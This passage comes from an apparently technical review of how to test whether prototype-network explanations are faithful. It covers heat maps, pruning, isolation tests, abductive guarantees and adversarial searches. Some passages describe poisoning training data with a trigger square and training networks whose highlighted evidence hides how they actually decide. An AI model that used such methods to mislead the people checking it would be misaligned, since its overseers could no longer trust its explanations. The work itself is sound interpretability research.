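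None of the standard heat maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, although those for prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. Removing these two prototypes cut accuracy on the marked signs from 100 to 21.6 per cent, but refitting the last layer's weights, without changing the other eight prototypes, raised it again to 88.8 per cent. Accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. If the remaining prototypes had represented the sign itself, refitting should have helped with clean signs too. They must also have contained information about the square, even though their heat maps highlighted other regions.

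Gautam and colleagues trained another network with the square on only half of the stop signs. The heat maps linked prototypes 4 and 9 to the square, but removing both left accuracy on marked signs at 100 per cent. PRP's maps explain this result, since they highlighted the square strongly for seven of the ten prototypes and weakly for the other three.

A PRP map shows which pixels contributed to a match in one image, but the match or the prediction might survive without them. This second network, for example, recognised 94.6 per cent of clean stop signs, so it usually didn't need the square. Gautam and colleagues also started from a random image and added the most relevant pixels of a stop sign step by step. Two of the network's prototypes had high scores from the start, so they matched random noise strongly.

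A deliberate attack on the training data gave similar results. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The network then classified only 1 per cent of marked stop signs correctly. In the heat maps, a single speed-limit prototype appeared responsible, but removing it raised accuracy to just 6.5 per cent, and refitting the last layer lowered it to 2.5 per cent. They concluded that pruning would not work and instead used the PRP maps to find the marked training images. The best grouping method they tried sorted 99.4 per cent of the images correctly.

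An evaluator can copy this design with a scanner mark or a patch of sensor noise. Any test that removes a prototype should include refitting, because removal alone can give badly misleading results. A small yellow square is easy to find, so a picture that highlights it could still miss a diffuse shortcut, such as a patient's position on the X-ray table.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

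Deleting the highlighted pixels shows whether they matter to the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, keep those pixels unchanged and alter the rest of the image. If the highlighted region fully determined the match, these changes would not affect it. Changing the pixels at the matched location would test robustness instead.

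For each test photograph, their procedure takes the prototype with the highest activation and draws a box around the top 10 per cent of its enlarged similarity map. An optimisation method called projected gradient descent then looks for changes outside the box that lower the activation as much as possible. It takes 40 steps and can change each pixel value by up to 0.01 per step, or 0.4 in total. The evaluator compares the explanation before and after:

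- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Moving a box of 60 by 60 pixels sideways by 8 pixels gives a change of about 24 per cent.
- Activation change is the fall in the activation as a share of its original value. If an activation falls from 4.0 to 3.05, the change is 0.95 / 4.0, or about 24 per cent.
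- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one.

Sacha and colleagues ran the test on the bird photographs, with ResNet-34 as the backbone and three training runs per model. They also tried training methods meant to make matches more local. In the table, "masked" marks the version of each model they judged best after this training. Lower numbers are better in the three columns that measure change.

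| Model | Location change (%) | Rank change | Activation change (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, masked | 8.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| TesNet, masked | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, masked | 30.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
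| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, masked | 20.7 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

In the standard ProtoPNet, changing pixels outside the box can therefore reduce the activation by nearly a quarter on average and push the chosen prototype below 13 or 14 more prototypes from other classes. The location figure is less alarming than it may sound because a shift of a few pixels can produce it, but an average can also hide a few large jumps.

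TesNet does much better, but its activation figure is not directly comparable with ProtoPNet's because the two models score matches differently. With ProtoPNet's formula and ε at 0.0001, a fall from 4.0 to 3.05 means that the squared distance rose from about 0.019 to 0.050. If the vectors had length 1, the same movement would reduce their cosine similarity by only 1.6 per cent, from 0.991 to 0.975. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's similarity function is mainly responsible for its good results, since removing its special training penalties made little difference. Rank change is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the order of the scores. It was 2.9 for TesNet and 13.5 for ProtoPNet, which suggests that TesNet's advantage is partly real.

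The masked training hides between one and six rectangles in about half of the training images, by adding noise or by replacing them with grey or random pixels. It also runs each image through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and penalises any change in the similarity map. This second run makes training about 40 per cent longer. TesNet did best with hidden rectangles alone, ProtoPNet benefited from both the rectangles and the second run, and ProtoPool barely improved.

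These gains do not prove that the matches became local, because a network trained on damaged images may learn to tolerate damage while still using the surroundings when they are intact. Changing the backbone gives better evidence for the role of the receptive field. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation change fell from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2, without any masked training.

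The permitted change of 0.4 is large if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, since it could turn a mid-grey background almost white. But if the software applies the limit after the usual rescaling of colours, 0.4 is only about 9 per cent of the range from black to white. An evaluator should report which scale applies and repeat the test with smaller limits. Because the procedure searches for the most harmful change, its results show how much the surroundings can affect a match, which may be far more than they do in ordinary photographs. Even a result of zero would not prove that the surroundings have no effect, since the search might have missed a harmful change.

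Comparing published PLC and PAC scores also requires checking their definitions, because papers use these abbreviations differently. Sacha and colleagues use them for location change and activation change, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) keeps those meanings. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) gives them new ones, but it separates changes in the picture, the similarity map and the final score, which helps to show where an explanation went wrong.

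### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each tile of an image as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. After several layers, the token at the position of a bird's head may contain information about its tail or the branch it sits on. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which presents a transformer for medical images, therefore warns that the position of an influential token at the output may not identify the part of the input responsible.

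This makes some heat maps hard to interpret. In two examples in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone had its strongest matches scattered mostly over the background. The heat map would look the same whether the network relied on the background or the background tokens held information about the object.

Ma and colleagues applied Sacha and colleagues' test to ProtoViT. They measured a location change of 21.7 per cent, a rank change of 1.3 and an activation change of 2.9 per cent, while accuracy fell from 85.4 to 82.8 per cent. ProtoViT did better on rank and activation than all the standard convolutional models in the table. Ma and colleagues concluded that ProtoViT was at least as robust as those models, but acknowledged that it was not immune to misalignment.

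Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion more recently in *Keeping Parts Honest*. For each highlighted region separately, they removed every tile outside it before the image entered the transformer, so that no information could leak in from elsewhere. The model then classified the bird from the results. Accuracy fell from 82.9 to 42.6 per cent for a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone, from 84.0 to 35.7 per cent for ProtoPFormer, and from 82.5 to 0.7 per cent for ProtoViT. Guessing among the 200 species would score 0.5 per cent.

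A network trained only on whole photographs might fail on isolated regions because they are unfamiliar. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on isolated regions. Accuracy recovered to 54.3 per cent for ProtoPNet, 43.1 for ProtoPFormer and 15.4 for ProtoViT, all far below their original levels. ProtoViT's regions are also very small, and it scored 44.8 per cent when given the larger regions from Tomczyk and colleagues' own method. ProtoViT's accuracy therefore fell partly because so little of the bird was left, but the larger regions did not restore it to its original level.

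Tomczyk and colleagues also removed only the highlighted region, leaving the rest of the photograph in place. Across five part-based and prototype-based transformers and three kinds of replacement (a constant colour, blur and noise), between 62 and 108 per cent of the evidence credited to a region remained after its pixels were removed. They attribute this to leakage from the rest of the image.

That explanation may be incomplete for ProtoViT. Masking a region with the constant colour left 82.5 per cent of its evidence, but masking everything except the region also changed the evidence by only 9.8 per cent. The region and its surroundings may each be enough to produce the match, or the score may have a high minimum that hardly depends on the image.

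A constant floor would not affect another of their measurements, the rank correlation between the contribution a model displays for each region and the actual effect of removing that region. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the regions in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.17 for ProtoPNet, 0.14 for ProtoPFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT, so these models' displayed contributions are almost useless for predicting which region matters most.

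ProtoViT's good result in the outside-the-box test is compatible with this. Ma and colleagues used a version of ProtoViT with a larger backbone, but the tests also differ. Sacha and colleagues' procedure disturbs the surroundings within a limit and leaves much of their content recognisable, whereas isolation removes them completely. A match can therefore withstand the disturbance and still depend on context. To support a claim that the boxed region alone drives the match, the match must hold up in the isolation test.

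Tomczyk and colleagues built a model, IsoPartFormer, to meet this requirement. It divides the object into parts and processes each part alone. It also processes pairs of parts together and lists what each pair adds separately in the explanation. On the bird photographs it scored 91.9 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent when they let information flow between all the parts. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects was 0.94.

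In another check, they replaced one part with the same part from a bird of a different species. The contributions of the other parts barely changed, which is strong evidence that each contribution comes from the region shown. However, IsoPartFormer's prototypes are learned vectors, and it illustrates them with the closest parts from training images. Ma and colleagues' objection to unprojected prototypes therefore still applies, because the picture of "that" may not be what the model used in the comparison.

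### Limiting the receptive field

Some designers change the network to try to make the highlighted region faithful. *SIC* (2025) compares images with typical training examples and uses B-cos networks, whose outputs split exactly into contributions from individual pixels. These contributions satisfy completeness because they sum to the output, but the size of each one may still depend on other pixels. Removing regions is therefore still a useful check, and Tomczyk and colleagues used it on their own model even though its contributions also add up exactly.

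Proto-BagNet, by Djoumessi and colleagues, uses mostly very small windows in its backbone, so each feature vector depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels in an image of 496 by 496. Each prototype contributes only to its own class. A prototype's score is the average of its five best matches in the image, rather than the single best one, because signs of disease may appear in several places.

Djoumessi and colleagues trained Proto-BagNet to detect drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. An ophthalmologist marked the drusen in 40 test images, and 84 per cent of the patches that the disease prototypes matched contained drusen. She could also describe what each disease prototype showed. When the researchers blacked out everything except the matched patches, the model's ability to separate healthy from diseased eyes hardly changed, with an area under the curve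 of 0.992 in both cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Removing the patches that matched disease prototypes lowered the predicted probability of drusen by 0.42 on average.

The standard procedure, drawing a box around the top 5 per cent of the similarity map, would have obscured this result. When Djoumessi and colleagues tried it, the box covered the whole retina even for Proto-BagNet, so they had to draw the 33 by 33 receptive field of each matching cell instead. Receptive fields can be drawn for any convolutional prototype network, but for a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 the box covers most of the image, which is accurate but tells the user almost nothing.

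Proto-BagNet's locality came with lower accuracy. It classified 96.8 per cent of the 498 test images correctly, compared with 99.8 per cent for ProtoPNet, or about 16 errors against 1. It missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed about 1. Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable, but the additional missed cases might matter in screening. They attribute part of the loss to other design choices, such as averaging several matches, so the small receptive field may not explain all of it.

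Drusen also suit this design because they are small enough to fit inside a single patch. A pattern such as the Madden-Julian Oscillation, which depends on winds and storms thousands of kilometres apart, would need a much larger receptive field or an explicit way to combine distant patches.

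## Testing whether the prototypes shown are enough to fix the prediction

The ten or so matches shown to a user may not determine the prediction, even if every box is in the right place, because the matches not shown also count towards the class totals. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give an invented example in which the same explanation fits opposite predictions.

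### One explanation, two penguins

The network in the example tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. It represents these prototypes only as vectors, and the names in the table are for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, photo 1 | Activation, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
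| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photo 1, the emperor total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal total is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115. The network predicts a royal penguin, and a display of only the strongest match shows the royal beak as the reason. For photo 2, the emperor total rises to 137 while the royal total stays at 115, so the network predicts an emperor. The strongest match is still the royal beak, with a score of 8.

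Showing two matches is enough to settle the prediction for photo 1. The user then knows that the royal beak scored 8, the neck patch scored 3 and nothing else scored above 3. ProtoPNet's scores can't fall below 0, so the emperor class does best if the emperor beak and the black-and-white body scored 3 and the royal crests scored 0. Even then, the emperor totals 81 and the royal penguin 95, so the emperor class trails by at least 14 whatever the three hidden scores are. Photo 2 no longer fits the explanation, because its neck patch scored 7.

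The neck patch adds nothing to the royal total and is evidence for the emperor. It belongs in the explanation because the matches appear from strongest to weakest, so no hidden match can score higher than the neck patch's low score.

### Abductive latent explanations

Soria and colleagues call this kind of sufficient explanation an abductive latent explanation. It is a set of statements about an input's internal features that guarantees the prediction. If f(x) stands for the features of an input x, and φ for the statements, an explanation of class c is correct when

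for every input x, if φ holds for f(x), then the network assigns x to class c.

An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any statement would break the guarantee.

The simplest way to build one follows the penguin example:

1. Add the highest activation not yet on the list. All activations still off the list must lie between 0 and this value.
2. For each rival class, imagine the worst case. Give a hidden prototype the highest value allowed if its weight favours the rival over the predicted class, and 0 otherwise.
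3. Stop if the predicted class still wins against every rival. Otherwise, return to step 1.

This method uses only the order of the activations. The distances between prototypes give more information, because they are fixed once training ends. If z is the feature vector at one location and p and q are two prototypes, the triangle inequality states that

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

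where d is ordinary distance, not squared distance. Suppose that z is 0.2 from p, and that p is 1 from q. Then z must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from q. In ProtoPNet's formula with ε at 0.0001, the match with p scores 3.26, and the match with q must score between 0.53 and 0.94. A strong match with one prototype therefore rules out a strong match with a distant one at the same location.

A prototype's activation is its highest score over all locations, so a useful upper bound on the activation requires an upper bound on the score at every location. These explanations therefore list pairs of a location and a prototype. The software adds pairs until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that are unnecessary for the guarantee.

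Soria and colleagues also tried a tighter bound based on spheres. If z is at distance 1 from each of two prototypes that are 1.6 apart, it must lie exactly 0.6 from their midpoint. Each further prototype can shrink the region where z could be.

### How many matches a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. Among the datasets, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR sets contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals. The table gives the average size of an explanation for correct and wrong predictions.

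| Dataset | Prototypes | Strongest matches needed (correct / wrong) | Pairs needed with the triangle inequality (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 / none sampled | 6.2 / none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 / 61.9 | 6.6 / 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 / 940.8 | 276.7 / 394.3 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 / 525.5 | 394.8 / 973.5 |
| Pets | 370 | 67.9 / 122.8 | 748.9 / 18,130 |
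| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 / 140.6 | 992.1 / 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 / 352.0 | 670.9 / 98,000 |

The two kinds of explanation are not directly comparable. For birds, each entry in a list of strongest matches covers 49 locations, because it gives the score at one location and an upper limit for the other 48. The 217 matches so correspond to about 10,630 pairs, while explanations that use the triangle inequality need only 671. But nobody can follow an argument with 671 steps, and Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable. They regard the size as a finding about the networks.

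They conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading, because the average number of matches needed is above ten on every dataset except MNIST. An average can't establish that, since many correctly classified car photographs could need fewer than ten matches even though their average is 12.3. An earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, gives stronger evidence for its bird network. It found that ten matches were never enough to guarantee a prediction. The network was 68 per cent accurate and needed an average of 306 matches for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones.

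The procedure may also reject a list of prototypes that is enough to fix the prediction, because its worst case may combine activations that no photograph could produce, such as near-perfect matches to the heads of 50 different species. A list that passes is certainly enough. When a list fails, the workshop paper concludes that some input fits the explanation and gets a different label, but that doesn't follow unless someone finds such an input.

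Wrong predictions need longer explanations than correct ones in every row that includes them. With the triangle inequality, the wrong predictions for birds and pets needed every possible pair. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. An evaluator who does this should check that length indicates uncertainty better than the winning class's lead over the runner-up, which is much easier to calculate.

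### Other similarity measures

The distance bounds work only for networks that measure similarity by distance. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended them to other designs:

- TesNet uses cosine similarity, for which the usual triangle inequality fails, but the angles between vectors do obey it. If z has a cosine of 0.9 with p, and p has a cosine of 0.2 with q, the cosine between z and q must lie between −0.25 and 0.61.
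- In PIP-Net, the scores of all the prototypes at one location add up to 1. If one prototype scores 0.9 there, no other can score above 0.1.
- Gaussian prototypes have a width as well as a centre. Multiplying by the width turns their scores back into ordinary distances.
- In ProtoPool, the ceiling on an activation is the ceiling on the highest similarity minus the floor on the average that the model subtracts from it.

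Listing the strongest matches works for all these designs without special geometry. The average number needed, over correct and wrong predictions together, was:

| Model | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |

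No design is best on all three datasets. PIP-Net's list of prototypes can be shortened because most of its final weights are zero and none are negative. Listing every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class fixes that class's total exactly, and the software then adds only the prototypes needed to rule out the other classes. This cut the list for pets from 131 prototypes to 30.

The number of matches needed also varies between networks of the same design. ProtoPNet's average for birds was 239, 314 and 427 in the three papers, so an evaluator can't reuse a published figure. PIP-Net's average of 18 for birds has a standard deviation of 38, which suggests many short lists and a few very long ones. The share of test inputs for which the displayed matches are enough would be more informative than an average.

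For ProtoPNet, listing the strongest matches took about a second per bird photograph, while the sphere method took 41 minutes on average. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, both geometric methods exceeded the time limit on the bird photographs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the model's internal features, not pixels, and the workshop paper acknowledges that it assumes the backbone represents the image properly. Two photographs that look identical to a person may have different features. A scientist can therefore claim that any input with these activations gets the same label, but not that any bird that looks like this one does.

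The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the matched features are meaningful. If a few matches to scanner marks are enough to fix a diagnosis, they are a valid sufficient explanation, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

The statements also require the listed activations to be exactly the same. But in the penguin example, the royal beak's score could fall from 8 to just above 6.6 and the emperor still couldn't tie. An evaluator can calculate this margin for any explanation and should report it with the list.

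### Deleting a match

A quicker test is whether the prediction changes without a given match. The evaluator sets the prototype's final-layer weights to zero, which removes its contribution from every class total, and recomputes the prediction. Without the royal beak, the totals for photo 1 are 47 for the emperor and 35 for the royal penguin, so the prediction changes. Removing any one of the other four prototypes doesn't change it.

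Being needed for a prediction is different from being enough to guarantee it. The royal beak was needed, but naming it alone did not guarantee the prediction. Naming the royal beak and the neck patch together does guarantee it, but deleting both still leaves the royal penguin ahead by 35 to 17, because the neck patch had counted toward the emperor penguin.

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, used deletion to test a language model with prototypes, which classifies a text by comparing it with learned examples. They calculated two scores from the predicted class's total:

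- Comprehensiveness is the fraction of the total lost when they delete the most similar prototypes. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fraction lost when they keep only those prototypes. Lower is better.

For the royal beak, comprehensiveness is (115 − 35) / 115, or 0.70, and sufficiency is (115 − 80) / 115, or 0.30. Keeping only the beak gives totals of 80 to 0, so an explanation that also fits photo 2 would pass the keep-only test. That test sets the hidden activations to zero, while an abductive explanation has to hold for every value they could take.

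Both scores also leave out the rival classes. Deleting the beak and the neck patch together gives the same comprehensiveness of 0.70, even though the predicted class stays the same. It is better to record the predicted class's lead over the runner-up and whether the label changes.

Xie and colleagues deleted between 1 and 50 per cent of the prototypes on four text datasets. Deleting more of the most similar prototypes generally lowered the total further, whereas deleting the least similar ones had little effect. They treat this as evidence of faithfulness, but the comparison is weak because the total is a weighted sum of similarities, so the prototypes with the lowest similarities will usually matter least in any such network.

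Deleting random prototypes is a fairer comparison. The evaluator deletes the displayed matches, then repeatedly deletes the same number of random prototypes instead, and compares the changes in the lead. For photo 1, deleting one random prototype changes the prediction one time in five. In a network with 2,000 prototypes, most randomly chosen prototypes belong to other classes and contribute little to the predicted class, so the evaluator should also draw random sets from the predicted class's own prototypes.

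A small effect doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong, because other prototypes may carry the same evidence. *Beyond Patches* (2025) measures how much accuracy falls after removing a model's most important concepts. It reports that adding a module that extracts a sparse set of concepts raised this fall from 4.9 to 55.6 per cent on the birds, with three concepts removed. The score also tended to be higher for models with fewer prototypes, so it partly measures how concentrated the evidence is.

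Refitting the last layer is wrong for this test because it creates a different network, and the claim is about a prediction the original network has already made. Refitting was essential earlier, to find out whether other prototypes also contained the planted yellow square.

### Language models that ranked and labelled their prototypes wrongly

Xie later co-wrote *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which identifies two points where the explanations from proto-lm and similar models differ from the models' calculations.

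Proto-lm and a similar model, ProtoTEx, rank the prototypes to display by their similarity to the input and ignore the final weights. In the penguin example, this ranking would present the emperor's neck patch as the second reason for predicting a royal penguin, although it contributes 0 to that class. The royal crests contribute 30 but would rank below the neck patch because their activation is lower.

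The other fault is that the text shown for each prototype plays no part in the prediction. These models show the training text whose encoding is closest to the prototype vector, but they compare the input with the vector itself, because they lack ProtoPNet's projection step. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its text for proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, and it was above zero for every prototype. A deletion test can't detect this fault, because it removes the vector and doesn't use the text.

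The remedy proposed by Koulogeorge and colleagues ranks prototypes by similarity times weight, allows only positive weights, and adds the missing projection step. Average accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and by 0.64 for a third model, ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. They describe the losses as minor, which is fair for most of the combinations they tried, but the accuracy of one version of ProtoTEx fell from 77.6 to 63.1 per cent on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

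The new ranking can still mislead slightly because it would count the black back and white belly as a reason for predicting royal, even though they add 5 to the royal total and 7 to the emperor's. Ranking by the difference between the two contributions would avoid this.

### Graph networks and random explanations

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared models' explanations with random ones for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. They tested ProtGNN, two versions of another prototype design called PIGNN, and one model without prototypes. Each model explains its prediction by highlighting part of the graph. The researchers kept only that part, then removed only that part, and did the same with random parts of equal size.

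The table gives some of the results for the prototype models. Each figure is the average share of test graphs on which the change affected whether the prediction was correct. For a good explanation, the figure is low when the explanation is kept and high when it is removed.

| Model and data | Keep only the explanation | Keep only a random part | Remove the explanation | Remove a random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
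| PIGNN, drug molecules | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ProtGNN, drug molecules | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ProtGNN, mutagens | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| PIGNN, one artificial shape | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN, pairs of artificial shapes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The fourth row is the most damaging. The label depends only on whether the graph contains a house shape or a ring of five nodes, and PIGNN classified every test graph correctly. Yet removing its explanation made a difference to only 1 per cent of the graphs, so the rest of the graph was nearly always enough for the network to make the same prediction. The identical figures in the last row suggest that the network gives the same label to almost any fragment, in which case the test can't be used to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

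The results for mutagens are less certain than they look because the dataset has only 188 molecules. Each test set has about 19, so a difference of 0.08 corresponds to between one and two molecules.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the software translates a prototype match into nodes and links. ProtoPNet has a similar problem when it translates a grid cell into a box.

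The later paper *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of three models depended on how the graphs were altered. Some common scores also fail to penalise explanations padded with unnecessary links. When an explanation grew from the top 30 to the top 90 per cent of a graph's links, one such score rose slightly, from 18 to 21. A score based on removing a fixed number of links correctly fell, from 54 to 34.

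Removing parts of a graph also produces graphs unlike those in the training data. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) reviews this problem, along with attempts to fix it by retraining or fine-tuning. Deleting a prototype's contribution has an advantage here because the input and its features stay the same and only a simple sum changes.

A minimal explanation that is enough to fix the prediction can still fail a faithfulness test. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, such explanations score zero on a measure that combines sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a molecule has two toxic groups, and either one is enough to determine the label. An explanation that names only one group is sufficient, but it leaves out half of the evidence, and deleting that group doesn't change the prediction. A short list of prototypes can fail in the same way.

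A more serious failure can occur when one part of a network selects the explanation and another part uses it to make the prediction. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs labelled by whether they contain more red or blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The first part of the network counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The second part predicts the correct label every time from the highlighted node's colour. The highlighted node is therefore enough to fix the prediction, but it doesn't show that the network counted the red and blue nodes.

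Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three kinds of network to behave this way. In one task, the networks judged the sentiment of sentences while highlighting only punctuation, and lost no more than 2 points of accuracy. Depending on the network and the data, the keep-only test rejected between 8 and 93 per cent of these worthless explanations, and the removal test between 4 and 58 per cent. A new test that combines several kinds of alteration rejected between 48 and 100 per cent. The same behaviour appeared in networks that nobody had manipulated.

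These three networks don't use prototypes, but a prototype network is similarly divided into a backbone and a final sum. The backbone could in principle compute the species from the whole bird and encode it in the feature vector for a patch of sky. The match to a "sky" prototype would then be necessary and sufficient for the prediction, so it would pass the deletion check and satisfy the definition of an abductive latent explanation. An evaluator would have to change the pixels to discover that the prediction depends on the bird.

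## Testing whether the explanation survives small changes to the input

An evaluator can test whether an explanation is stable by changing an input slightly and comparing the explanations before and after. For example, two photographs of the same sparrow, taken a second apart, differ slightly in almost every pixel. If a network matches a prototype to the bird's head in one photograph and to its belly in the other, a scientist has little reason to trust either match. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, call this kind of stability "continuity". They expect the same explanation only when the model gives both inputs the same label, since a new label normally comes with a new explanation.

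### Three kinds of change

- Ordinary variation comes from the instrument or from the handling of the data, as with compression, sensor noise and differences in brightness. Testing with it shows how the explanation will behave in use, but only for the variations tested.
- Random noise is a set of small random numbers, usually from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, that the evaluator adds to the pixels. It is easy to reproduce, which makes it useful for comparing networks, but it may not resemble the noise of a particular instrument.
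- An adversarial perturbation is the result of a deliberate search for a harmful change. A successful search proves that such a change exists within the size limit, but not that it is likely to occur.

### How the search works

Most of these searches use projected gradient descent, which needs full access to the network. The evaluator first chooses a goal that a computer can score, such as "the prototype matches the stomach more strongly than the head". The software then repeats three steps:

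1. Calculate, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the goal score. This set of slopes is the gradient.
2. Move every value by one small, fixed step in the direction that helps.
3. Bring any value that has moved beyond the permitted limit back to the limit. This is the "projection", which has nothing to do with the projection of prototypes in training.

In symbols, one round is

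xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where xₜ is the image after t rounds, α is the step size, gₜ is the gradient, and Clip keeps every value within ε of the original image. Suppose that a pixel starts at 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a step of 2 and a limit of 8. It can reach 128 in four rounds and go no higher, but later rounds may lower it again as the other pixels change.

A failed search may have missed a harmful change, so a certificate, which proves that no change within the limit alters the result, is stronger evidence. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) reports both attack results and certificates for the labels of a prototype classifier that was right on 87.9 per cent of unaltered inputs. At the middle of three attack sizes, it was still right on 63.8 per cent of inputs under attack, but the proofs covered only 15.5 per cent.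 The share it would get right under any change of that size lies between the two. At the largest size, the figures were 46.2 and 0.2 per cent, so the certificates guaranteed almost nothing. An explanation would need its own proof, since it can change while the label stays the same.

### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

The founding study of this question for part-prototype networks is *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues. They reasoned that people can understand a ProtoPNet's explanation only if the patches the network scores as similar are the same ones people see as similar. They therefore looked for patches that the network scores as similar but that look different to a person, and vice versa.

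For the first of these experiments, they trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched to a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for pixel changes that would raise the prototype's similarity at a different place and lower it at the original one, altering only the patches at those two locations. The search ran for 40 rounds in steps of 2/255 and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range from black to white.

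In one example, the network first matched a prototypical head to the bird's head. After a change to the photograph that a person could not see, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. The network still classified the species correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues then measured how often the attack worked on 200 test photographs for each of two backbones. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on images with harmful changes added, so that it learns to classify those images correctly.

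| Backbone and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when an attack targets the label (%) | Photographs on which the attack moved a prototype (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

The success rates are high partly because the test is lenient. An attack counted as successful if it moved the match for any one of a photograph's five strongest prototypes, and the new location didn't have to be far from the old one. The results show that the attack could move at least one of the main matches in nearly every photograph, but not that it could move all of them or always produce an absurd match.

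The labels survived because the search did not target them. When a similar attack targeted labels, the accuracy of both standard networks fell to zero. So the experiment gives no reason to think that a ProtoPNet's labels are more robust than its explanations.

Adversarial training cut the success rate by more than half, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because each network's 200 photographs came from those it had classified correctly, so the less accurate networks were probably tested on easier photographs. The training was designed to keep the predicted labels from changing, and a method that penalised moved prototypes directly might do better.

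### An earlier attack on whole-image prototypes

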